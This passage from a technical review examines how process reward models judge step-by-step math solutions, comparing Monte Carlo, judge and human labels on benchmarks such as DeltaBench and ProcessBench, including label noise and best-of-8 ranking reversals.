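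Monte Carlo labels penalize repaired mistakes less, since a mistaken step gets a hard label of 1 if the completer recovers from it. However, in *Beyond the First Error*, hard labels from two completers matched on only 79% of steps, and they matched less often in solutions with more steps.

The choice of rule matters a lot for reasoning models because they discard many of their errors. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a trace depend on each other, found that most errors in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces were not used to derive the final answer. In a manual check of unused errors, the model had abandoned the approach in 40.0% of cases, explicitly corrected the error in 33.3%, and rejected the underlying assumption in 10%. A rule that counts only errors that affect the answer would therefore leave most of the errors in these traces unlabeled.

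Wang and colleagues grade errors by severity instead. In one Nemotron trace, step 21 states that a set with a certain property cannot contain consecutive numbers, and step 22 corrects this to no three consecutive numbers. Their panel of language models rated the error minor. It rated another step fatal because the trace broke off before using the formula it had derived. Severity grades record a corrected error without treating it like a failed solution, but Wang and colleagues did not check the grades against human judgement.

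### DeltaBench

DeltaBench is the main benchmark with human labels for long reasoning traces that correct themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. The set has 562 traces on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on science and 147 on general reasoning.

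The researchers split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the resulting steps into sections that each dealt with one subtask, giving 16 sections per trace on average. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees then recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, and whether any reflection in it worked. They judged about 27% of the reasoning redundant and 67.8% of the reflections useless.

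DeltaBench used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so it is a weak test of whether a PRM accepts fully correct traces.

The main score is the ordinary F1, not balanced F1, for identifying the faulty sections in each trace, averaged over all traces. The table gives it for two ways of setting the decision threshold. The last column, which needs no threshold, is the share of traces in which the PRM gave its lowest score to a faulty section.

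| PRM | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | DeltaBench F1, main threshold | DeltaBench F1, lowest-5% threshold | Lowest-scored section faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 12.0 | 30.9 | 12.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 9.5 | 29.7 | 9.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 31.9% |
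| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 2.2 | 23.5 | 31.6% |

The main threshold is one standard deviation below the PRM's mean score over the whole dataset. This threshold can fail badly for a PRM that gives many scores near 0. If 60% of a PRM's scores were 0 and 40% were 1, the mean would be 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.49. The threshold would be below 0, so the PRM would flag nothing.

Something like this probably happened to the Skywork models, which also rejected many correct steps on ProcessBench. With a threshold at the lowest 5% of scores, Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 rises from 2.2 to 23.5. He et al. think this method overstates how well PRMs perform, because it forces each one to flag a fixed share of sections. Even so, the F1 of 2.2 reflects the threshold more than the model's ability, since the model's lowest-scored section was faulty in nearly a third of traces.

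Among the critics, GPT-4-turbo did best with an F1 of 40.8, followed by GPT-4o-mini with 37.8. Reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4, and o1-mini, which was the best critic on ProcessBench in 2024, scored 19.9. Some reasoning models did not follow the critique instructions, and o1-preview often assumed that a trace was correct.

He and colleagues tested the three generators as critics of their own and each other's traces. All three did worse on their own traces, and DeepSeek-R1's F1 was 36% lower on its own than on the others'. The paper does not report PRM scores separately for each generator.

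DeepSeek-R1 may have done worse on its own traces partly because of the kinds of errors it makes. Only 3.1% of its errors were calculation errors, compared with 17.9% of QwQ's, and most critics found calculation errors the easiest to recognise. DeepSeek-R1's own errors were therefore harder to judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because QwQ also did worse on its own traces.

### Newer models on the same labels

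Wang and colleagues tested critics from 2026 on 1,226 of the DeltaBench traces and used the same prompt to test them on Hard2Verify's written proofs. The table gives balanced F1 over individual steps or sections.

| Critic | Hard2Verify | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that debate | 82.3 | 61.5 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy on DeltaBench, averaged over faulty and sound sections, was also 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are a more likely cause of this low score than the model's ability, since it checks olympiad proofs well and DeltaBench's traces are often about easier problems. According to Wang and colleagues, DeltaBench's published scoring code counts a section as faulty if annotators marked it wrong or not useful. A sound attempt that the model writing the solution later dropped can therefore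 count as an error, though neither a critic looking for mistakes nor a PRM trained on correctness has reason to flag it.

Another 2026 benchmark, LensBench, avoids some of this ambiguity by inserting the errors. In *ReasoningLens* (2026), researchers took long traces, used GPT-5.4 to remove those that already had errors, and added errors of chosen types, which people then verified. They inserted errors because natural ones are very unevenly spread across types. As with PRMBench, the inserted mistakes may be unnatural, and a reasoning model might have repaired them.

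### PRMs trained on long traces

Zou and colleagues first tested whether existing PRMs could judge traces by having Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B score DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini traces for 1,000 problems. The scores for the two generators overlapped heavily, while scores for their final responses separated them more clearly. They took this as a sign that the PRM handles responses better than traces, but nobody had labelled the steps, and two generators of similar quality should get similar scores.

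In their second, more practical test, the researchers had each PRM pick the best 1,000 of 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on its selection. The fine-tuned model solved 77.0% of 500 MATH problems when Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored the traces and 77.8% when that PRM scored only the final responses, a difference of four problems. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the difference was one problem. Both cases used the same generator, so the PRM's trouble with traces seems to have done little harm here.

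ReasonFlux-PRM, which Zou and colleagues then built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and responses. Its step label combines three scores:

- similarity between the step and the final response, measured with text embeddings
- similarity to the previous step, compared with steps from unrelated traces
- a language model's judgement of the step's logic, for which they suggest GPT-4o

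A fourth score covers the whole trace. A language model summarises the trace's strategy as a template, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tries the problem five times by following that template, and the score is the share of correct answers.

Only the third score checks whether a step is correct, so a false step on the right topic can score well on the first two, and a sound step in an abandoned approach may score badly. The third score depends on a judge that may be unreliable on this kind of text. In *Beyond the First Error*, human checkers accepted only 66.8% of GPT-4o's verdicts on self-correcting solutions, compared with 96.3% of o1's.

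A model fine-tuned on 1,000 traces that ReasonFlux-PRM-7B selected solved 84.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 78.8% for a model fine-tuned on a set that people had curated. These results show how useful whole traces are for training, but they don't measure how accurately the PRM finds errors. In one published example, the PRM's scores fall from above 0.9 to about 0.3 at a wrong step and stay low. But that trace contains no correction, so it doesn't show how the PRM scores a recovery.

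*Beyond the First Error* tests its 7B PRM more directly. The PRM was trained on 1.7 million labels that a reasoning model assigned under the propagation and cessation rules. On 800 self-correcting solutions with step labels from o1 and human annotators, its F1 for recognising correct steps was 0.83. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 0.77, and the reported figures imply that a PRM that approved every step would score about 0.76.

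This comparison favours the new PRM because the test solutions and its training solutions share a generator, step format and labelling rules. But it also did well on solutions from another generator. For each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the researchers took ten solutions from a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at most two of them correct. The new PRM picked a correct solution for 16 problems, compared with 11 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

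The labels after the first error did little to help the PRM choose solutions. The researchers retrained it on the same solutions, but cut each off at its first error. Choosing among 64 candidates, the original PRM solved 396 of 500 MATH problems and the retrained one solved 390. On AIME 2024, they solved 7 and 6 of 30. The later labels may help more with scoring individual steps, which this experiment didn't measure.

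### Do they still work on short solutions?

Neither paper reports a ProcessBench score. *Beyond the First Error* tests its PRM on GSM8K, where it performs about as well as the others, but those solutions also came from the paper's self-correcting generator and averaged 2,339 tokens.

Pandit and colleagues tested ReasonFlux-PRM-7B on Hard2Verify, whose solutions are finished proofs. It scored 28.7 on the first-error task, compared with 32.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The reported averages imply that the ReasonFlux PRM located the error in 15 of 82 flawed proofs and accepted 12 of 18 correct ones, while the Qwen PRM located the error in 21 and accepted 8. The gap is small for so few proofs, but the results show no sign that training on traces helped with finished solutions.

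Reinforcement learning gives more favourable but less direct evidence. Zou and colleagues used each PRM's scores as part of the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes ordinary solutions. The model solved 77.2% of the MATH problems when trained with ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, 74.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 73.6% with a reward based only on answers. ReasonFlux-PRM can therefore be useful on short solutions, but a PRM that provides a better training reward does not necessarily detect errors better.

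### Author, length or definition

None of the six PRMs in the DeltaBench table was trained on solutions by any of the benchmark's three generators. This could explain some of their low scores, but the data includes no solutions from a familiar generator for comparison. The critics also scored much lower on DeltaBench than on Hard2Verify, which suggests a cause other than PRM training data.

Length seems to matter less for PRMs than for critics. On He et al.'s DeltaBench, critics' F1 was markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, while PRMs' scores stayed fairly stable. However, the PRMs scored so low at every length that their scores had little room to fall. DeltaBench also scores sections separately, which removes the first-error task's penalty on long solutions.

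*Beyond the First Error* comes closest to isolating the effect of self-correction. The researchers gave three PRMs two sets of solutions, all of which reached the right answer, and measured how often each PRM judged them correct. In one set every step was right, and in the other the solutions contained mistakes that later steps corrected.

| PRM | No wrong steps | Mistakes later repaired |
|---|---|---|
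| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the drop is a weakness, as the paper treats it, depends on the definition of error. If every wrong step counts, a PRM that rejects a solution because of its repaired mistake has found a real error, and the 27% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B could include some successful detections. Solutions with repaired mistakes are also probably longer and on harder problems, which would lower the scores under any definition.

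DeltaBench's annotations could help separate these explanations because they record correctness and usefulness separately. Scoring the same PRM outputs against errors alone would measure how much of the low score comes from sections that were correct but unhelpful. To measure the effect of which model wrote the solution, researchers would also need ordinary solutions and long traces from the same generators on the same problems, all labeled under the same rule.

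## Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared on the same benchmark

The method used to label training steps affects how well a PRM judges other models' solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared the three main labelling methods by training four PRMs from the same base model and testing them on ProcessBench. The PRM trained on human labels did best, followed by the one trained on judge labels and then the two trained on Monte Carlo labels. The Monte Carlo PRMs did worst partly because a Monte Carlo label depends on the completer as well as on the step.

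### Why a Monte Carlo label depends on its completer

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives the example of a problem asking for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution divides by 3 and 7 to get 481 and treats it as prime, which leads to 3 + 481 = 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A completer that continues from the faulty step will usually answer 484, but will occasionally test 481 for factors and answer 40.

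Suppose a completion from the faulty step reaches the right answer 20% of the time. Under the usual rule for hard labels, a step counts as correct if any of eight completions reaches the right answer. All eight fail with probability 0.8⁸ = 0.17, so the faulty step gets a "correct" label with probability 0.83. Labels like this may be why a PRM that the researchers trained on Monte Carlo data gave the step a score of 88.9 out of 100.

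The rule can also mark a correct step wrong. On a hard problem, a completer might reach the right answer from a correct step only 10% of the time, so all eight completions would fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. If the completer succeeds 60% of the time, that probability falls to 0.4⁸ = 0.0007.

If the completer succeeds from a step with probability p, the step gets a label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of completions. The formula has no term for whether the step is correct. The table uses invented success rates to show how the same two steps would be labeled with a weak and a strong completer when N is 8.

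| Step | Weak completer succeeds | Marked correct | Strong completer succeeds | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 10% | 57% | 60% | 99.9% |
| Wrong step | 1% | 8% | 20% | 83% |

The weak completer's labels are too harsh and the strong completer's are too lenient. Sampling 16 completions instead of 4 reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. At a 10% success rate, the chance of marking the correct step wrong falls from 0.66 to 0.19. At a 20% success rate, the chance of marking the wrong step correct rises from 0.59 to 0.97.

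Wang and colleagues, who made the Math-Shepherd data, labeled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared these human labels with Monte Carlo labels. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer and four completions per step, the hard Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels on 86% of steps. Accuracy fell with more completions, and the researchers suspected that more wrong steps were getting positive labels.

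They also found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer did much worse if its training data left out the questions it was labelling. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. This makes it less likely to fail from a correct step, but might also make it more likely to reach the right answer after a wrong step.

The 86% is probably too optimistic for harder problems. The noise-aware learning paper tested seven Qwen completers of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on human-labelled steps from PRM800K. Their hard labels agreed with the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63%, slightly less than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions to competition problems, so its steps are harder to label than typical grade-school ones.

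In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four small completers relabel the ProcessBench solutions, with eight completions from each step. They also had each completer attempt each problem 16 times from scratch and recorded the share of correct solutions. On problems that a completer rarely solved, its labels often placed the first error too early, as expected when correct steps have a low success rate.

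Labels that placed the error too late, or missed it, varied more by model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, these labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved, probably because it could repair other models' mistakes there. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were spread more evenly. Even on problems the completers could solve, the label often fell a step or two after the real error. A completer can recover from one mistake but eventually fails as more accumulate. ProcessBench gives no credit for naming an adjacent step, so these late labels count as wrong.

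Zheng and colleagues argued that Monte Carlo labels would fail on steps by other models because the labels depend on the model that wrote the solutions. Strictly, the labels depend on the model that completes the solutions, but the two models are often closely related. Zhang and colleagues, for example, completed each solution with a Qwen mathematics model of the same size as the one that generated it. A PRM trained on these labels learns which steps the completing model can build on, which may be a poor guide to whether a step by a Llama model is correct.

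But the arithmetic also shows that Monte Carlo labels can be wrong even for steps the completer wrote itself. A PRM trained on those wrong labels would do badly even on solutions by familiar generators. Zheng and colleagues' other objection, that solutions with right answers often contain faulty steps, also applies to familiar generators. A low ProcessBench score therefore doesn't establish that a Monte Carlo PRM transfers poorly, since wrong labels may have made it inaccurate on every generator.

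### Four PRMs from one base model

Zhang and colleagues compared four PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The first was trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The second was trained on 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models, with Monte Carlo labels based on eight completions per step from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. The third used the same solutions, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the steps. The fourth used the human labels in PRM800K, after the team removed problems that overlap with the test set. The table gives balanced F1 on each part of ProcessBench.

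| Labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with the fewest samples. They were also best on the two olympiad-level parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, even though the labels came from PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems. The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels did best on GSM8K, but its scores on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH were less than half its score on MATH.

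Monte Carlo labels suit grade-school problems. A good completer solves nearly all of them, so it rarely labels a correct step as wrong, and a correct final answer is strong evidence that the steps are correct. The human-labelled PRM had no grade-school problems in its training data. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo PRM located 62.3% of errors, the human-labelled PRM 53.1% and the judge-labelled PRM 44.0%. This part of the benchmark has only 207 flawed solutions, so the nine-point lead over human labels could be chance, but the 18-point lead over judge labels is too large to be chance.

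The next table breaks down the scores for the two PRMs trained on the same solutions and for the judge itself, prompted as a critic. The first number in each cell is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model located the first error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it passed.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, Monte Carlo labels | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
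| PRM, judge labels | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as critic | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |

On MATH, the judge-labelled and Monte Carlo PRMs locate about the same share of errors, and the judge-labelled one scores higher only because it rejects fewer correct solutions. On the olympiad-level parts, it also locates almost twice as many errors. The Monte Carlo PRM rejects more than half of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if its training labels often marked correct steps as wrong on problems the completer couldn't solve.

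However, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data has the opposite problem. It misses most errors, though it passes nearly all correct solutions. Both datasets use the same rule for hard labels, so the rule alone does not determine whether a PRM will be harsh or lenient. One possible cause is that Math-Shepherd's completer was trained on variations of the questions it labelled, so it may seldom have failed on them, even after a wrong step.

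When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges solutions itself, it averages 61.2 on ProcessBench, about 15 points more than the PRM trained on its labels. Some of this gap arises because the judge writes out its analysis and takes a majority vote over eight attempts, while the much smaller PRM scores each solution in one pass. The PRM kept the judge's tendency to pass solutions, and on every part of the benchmark it passes more correct solutions and locates fewer errors than the judge.

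### What differed besides the labels

Only the judge-labelled PRM and Qwen's Monte Carlo PRM were trained on the same solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them is good evidence that judge labels were better than Monte Carlo labels, at least with this judge and these completers. The gap would presumably widen with a more accurate judge and could reverse with a weaker one.

The ten-point gap between human and judge labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K also differs from the Qwen data in its generator, problems and step format, and is less than a third of the size. Lightman and colleagues also chose solutions that fooled their PRM at the time, while the Qwen team did not select solutions this way.

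How solutions were selected for labelling might explain some of the human labels' lead. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with their large PRM and compared ways of choosing solutions to label. They estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. They measured this by best-of-500 selection on MATH problems, so the figure may not hold for finding errors. But it suggests that 264,000 selected samples could be more useful than the same number chosen at random.

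The differences in size and generator should work against the human labels. Wang and colleagues used these two differences to explain why their Math-Shepherd PRM did better than one trained on PRM800K in best-of-N tests on MATH. Their dataset was four times larger, and they believed PRM800K was at a disadvantage because its GPT-4 solutions were unlike those of the Llama models they were testing. They suggested that this mismatch might make PRM800K invalid for this purpose.

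ProcessBench gives little support for that view. No GPT model wrote any of its solutions, yet the PRM trained on PRM800K beat the one trained on Math-Shepherd data by 27.6 points. On the first-error task, then, accurate labels on an unfamiliar generator's solutions can help much more than noisy labels on solutions from open models closer to those in the test. The two experiments do not directly conflict, because Wang and colleagues counted correct final answers, while ProcessBench counts correctly located errors.

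The base model doesn't explain the poor result for Math-Shepherd data either. The PRM built on a Qwen model averaged 28.9, and the original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on Mistral-7B, averaged 31.5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more Monte Carlo data helps, because their 860,000 samples did better than Math-Shepherd's 440,000. But the two datasets also differ in their problems, generators and completers. An earlier trial by the same team is evidence against this explanation. They trained a Monte Carlo PRM on a larger dataset, with six to eight solutions to each of roughly 500,000 problems, and its average score was 40.2, almost the same as the 40.1 for the smaller dataset.

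That earlier trial is also the closest thing in the paper to a test on generators seen in training. Some of its training solutions came from two of ProcessBench's generators, the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The 860,000 solutions came only from Qwen2-Math-Instruct models, none of which wrote any part of the benchmark.

| Training solutions by | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
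|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | 77.0 | 45.8 | 17.9 | 20.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2-Math models only | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Adding solutions by two of the benchmark's own generators to the training data made no visible difference to the Monte Carlo PRMs' scores, which suggests that unfamiliar generators are not the main reason these PRMs do badly. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of data changed too. Ding and colleagues found that a PRM trained on uncorrected Monte Carlo labels soon overfits to their mistakes, so the extra data could have cancelled out a gain from familiar generators. Both sets of generators are also Qwen mathematics models, so the change in style was probably small. Still, label noise seems a more likely cause of the low scores than unfamiliar generators.

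Another overlap is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both re-split the ProcessBench solutions into steps and supplied the judge labels. PRMs trained on its judgements may therefore do slightly better on steps whose boundaries it chose. This is conjecture, and the effect is probably small, because human experts decided where the errors were, the judge's training labels were for steps it had not re-split, and the judge itself scores only 61.2 on the benchmark. The human-labelled PRM also beat the judge-labelled one, even though any such advantage would have gone to the latter. Re-splitting the benchmark with a model from another family and scoring the PRMs again would test this.

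Researchers could compare the three kinds of label properly by adding judge and Monte Carlo labels to the PRM800K solutions and training one PRM on each set of labels. This would keep the generator, problems, step format and amount of data the same. Monte Carlo labels agree with human labels on only 61% to 67% of PRM800K steps, so the PRM trained on human labels would probably still perform best, but its lead might change considerably.

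### Keeping only the labels that agree

Since judge and Monte Carlo labels go wrong for different reasons, Zhang and colleagues combined them by consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, or both found no error. For example, they dropped a solution if the judge placed the first error at step 3 but step 4 was the first step from which all eight completions failed. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

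A hypothetical example shows why agreement between two labeling methods is informative. Suppose a flawed solution has six possible labels, one of them right, and each method picks the right label 50% of the time and each of the five wrong labels 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the methods agree on the right label in 25% of cases and on a wrong one in 5%. Keeping only the solutions where they agree leaves 30% of them, and 83% of the remaining labels are right.

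Real mistakes are less independent than this. If an error is subtle but easy to repair, the judge may overlook it and the completer may fix it, so both methods label the solution correct. Filtering can't remove that kind of mistake.

The filtered data, 40% of the full set, gave a much better ProcessBench score than Monte Carlo labels on all 860,000 solutions, and about the same score as judge labels on all of them. Filtering can therefore discard many solutions with little loss in performance, but on its own it didn't produce a better PRM than the judge's labels did.

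Filtering also changed the comparison between hard and soft labels. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels, which record how many completions succeeded, got closer to human labels as the number of completions grew, while hard labels did not. But their PRMs performed about equally well with either kind. Before filtering, Zhang and colleagues also found no difference, with both kinds averaging 40.2 on ProcessBench. After they filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better, both on ProcessBench and at choosing among solutions.

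They give two reasons. The first is that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step adds noise. The second is that eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The earlier example illustrates the first problem. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step on a hard problem, that step would get a soft label of about 0.1. If it repairs a wrong step 20% of the time, that step would get about 0.2, so the PRM would learn to score the wrong step higher.

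Hard labels need a cutoff for the share of completions that must succeed for a step to count as correct. The Qwen team tried every cutoff from 1/8 to 7/8 on the 3 million unfiltered samples, and results on both tests got worse as the cutoff rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if even one completion succeeds.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems that include images, gives a reason to doubt that rule. It argues that steps with only a few successful completions often succeed by accident, for example because the completer later corrected itself, and so behave like wrong steps labeled correct. The paper models this by flipping each label at random with probability η. If q is the true chance that a step is correct, the average squared size of its training update, at the best possible weights, is proportional to (1 −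 4η)q(1 − q) + η. A step that is certainly correct (q = 1) therefore causes no update when there is no label noise, but with noise its average squared update is proportional to η, which changes the weights without teaching the PRM anything.

Both results could be right, because the meaning of a single success depends on the problem. The table shows the probability of exactly one success in eight attempts for invented success rates.

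| Problem | Correct step | Wrong step | More likely after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the completer | 60% rate, 0.008 | 20% rate, 0.336 | Wrong, by about 43 to 1 |
| Hard for the completer | 10% rate, 0.383 | 2% rate, 0.139 | Correct, by about 3 to 1 |

These odds hold only if correct and wrong steps are equally common to begin with. On easy problems a higher cutoff would be better, but on hard ones it would reject many correct steps. The Qwen team used one cutoff for all its problems, and the lowest worked best on average. Varying the cutoff with how often the completer solves each problem might work better than any fixed cutoff.

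### The released PRMs, and wrong steps behind right answers

Qwen's released PRMs used hard labels, the lowest cutoff and consensus filtering. They average 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B) on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 for human labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench score, although the paper's own method beat it on the MATH subset. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low in the same comparison.

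Filtering alone does not explain how well the released PRMs do. On the 860,000 solutions, a PRM trained on filtered labels scored close to one trained on the judge's labels, which averaged 46.5. The released 7B model uses the same base model but scores 27 points higher than the judge-labeled PRM. It was trained on about four times as much filtered data, some of it generated by the same models that generated the benchmark's solutions.

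With unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, adding those generators and more data had made no difference. Extra data may help only once the labels are clean enough to learn from. But the familiar generators may have helped too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A PRM trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions by Qwen2-Math models alone would show how much the familiar generators mattered.

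The released PRMs also do much better on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. For each PRM, the table compares the share of these errors it located with the share it located across all flawed solutions in the same part of the benchmark.

| PRM | MATH, all flawed | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, all flawed | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd data | 18.9% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
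| Human labels, PRM800K | 48.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2% | 76.6% | 64.8% | 64.5% |

The PRM trained on human labels and the released PRMs locate these errors about as often as other errors. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data locates them half as often as other errors on MATH, and less than a third as often on Omni-MATH. Going by the published percentages, it located 19 errors in the 521 solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, compared with 174 for the PRM trained on human labels, 290 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 342 for the 72B version.

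### Why best-of-8 reverses the ranking

Zhang and colleagues also tested the same PRMs with best-of-8 selection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics and science test sets. The PRM chose the solution with the highest product of step scores, and the researchers counted how often its answer was right. The table also includes the released PRMs, an outcome reward model from the same team, and a majority vote among the eight answers.

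| Model or method | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo labels, Qwen data | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge labels, same Qwen data | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, outcome reward model | 38.9 | 68.9 |
| Majority vote | – | 66.2 |

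The PRMs trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels, judge labels and human labels rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data ranks last on both.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 checking only the final answer, which can be right even when some steps are faulty. A PRM that catches a faulty step may give a low score to a solution that would have counted as a success, while a PRM that misses the step is not penalized. Catching the error hurts the PRM's result only if it then scores a solution with a wrong answer higher. A perfect PRM would give both solutions low scores, so the problem affects PRMs that catch some errors and miss others.

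The outcome reward model's results are the clearest evidence that best-of-8 and ProcessBench measure different abilities. The model does nearly as well as the 72B PRM on best-of-8 but scores 38.9 on ProcessBench, where the PRM scores 78.3.

Some PRMs also behave much like outcome reward models. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, one very low step score largely determines it. For several older PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score falls on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs often select solutions by their answers rather than by the reasoning before them. Qwen's released PRMs do this much less often.

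How step scores are combined also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels do best when judged by the last score alone, whereas PRMs trained on human or judge labels do better with the product or the lowest score. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates at each step the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so its last score already reflects the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty many times.

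| Training data | Last step | Product | Lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, Monte Carlo labels | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| PRM800K, human labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

Math-Shepherd data beats human labels by 0.7 points with the last score but trails them by the same margin with the lowest score, so a researcher could report either ranking by choosing the scoring rule. Ding and colleagues reran the comparison with the lowest score on four test sets and also found human labels ahead, 69.3 to 68.3.

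The reversal is also small. The PRMs trained on the three main kinds of label are at most one point apart on best-of-8, compared with 16 points on ProcessBench, and none of them beats a majority vote. Most of Monte Carlo's one-point lead over human labels comes from Minerva Math, a test set of university-level science problems, where Monte Carlo labels score 41.9 and human labels 37.1. On the other six sets, Monte Carlo labels lead by about 0.4 points on average, though human labels are slightly ahead on OlympiadBench.

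Better labels can improve both ProcessBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trained three PRMs on the same 128,000 solutions, one with raw Monte Carlo labels and two with progressively corrected ones. With more correction, the ProcessBench average rose from 30.4 to 44.3 and then 57.4, and best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5 to 74.7 and then 75.9. The candidate solutions came from a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The reversal in the Qwen experiment is therefore not a general rule, and it may partly reflect the other differences between PRM800K and the Qwen data.

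## Newer ways of labelling steps and how they score on unfamiliar solutions

Several groups have looked for step labels that are cheaper or more accurate than the three main kinds, and most report a large improvement on ProcessBench. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the labels, because many of the new PRMs also start from a different base model or write out their reasoning before judging a step. In papers that change only the labels, the gain is usually two to four points.

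### Measuring progress instead of success

Hard Monte Carlo labels often mark a wrong step as correct because the completer repairs it. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares success rates before and after each step. Its relative progress estimate divides the share of completions that succeed from the end of the step by the share that succeed from just before it, and the step counts as correct if the ratio is at least 0.8.

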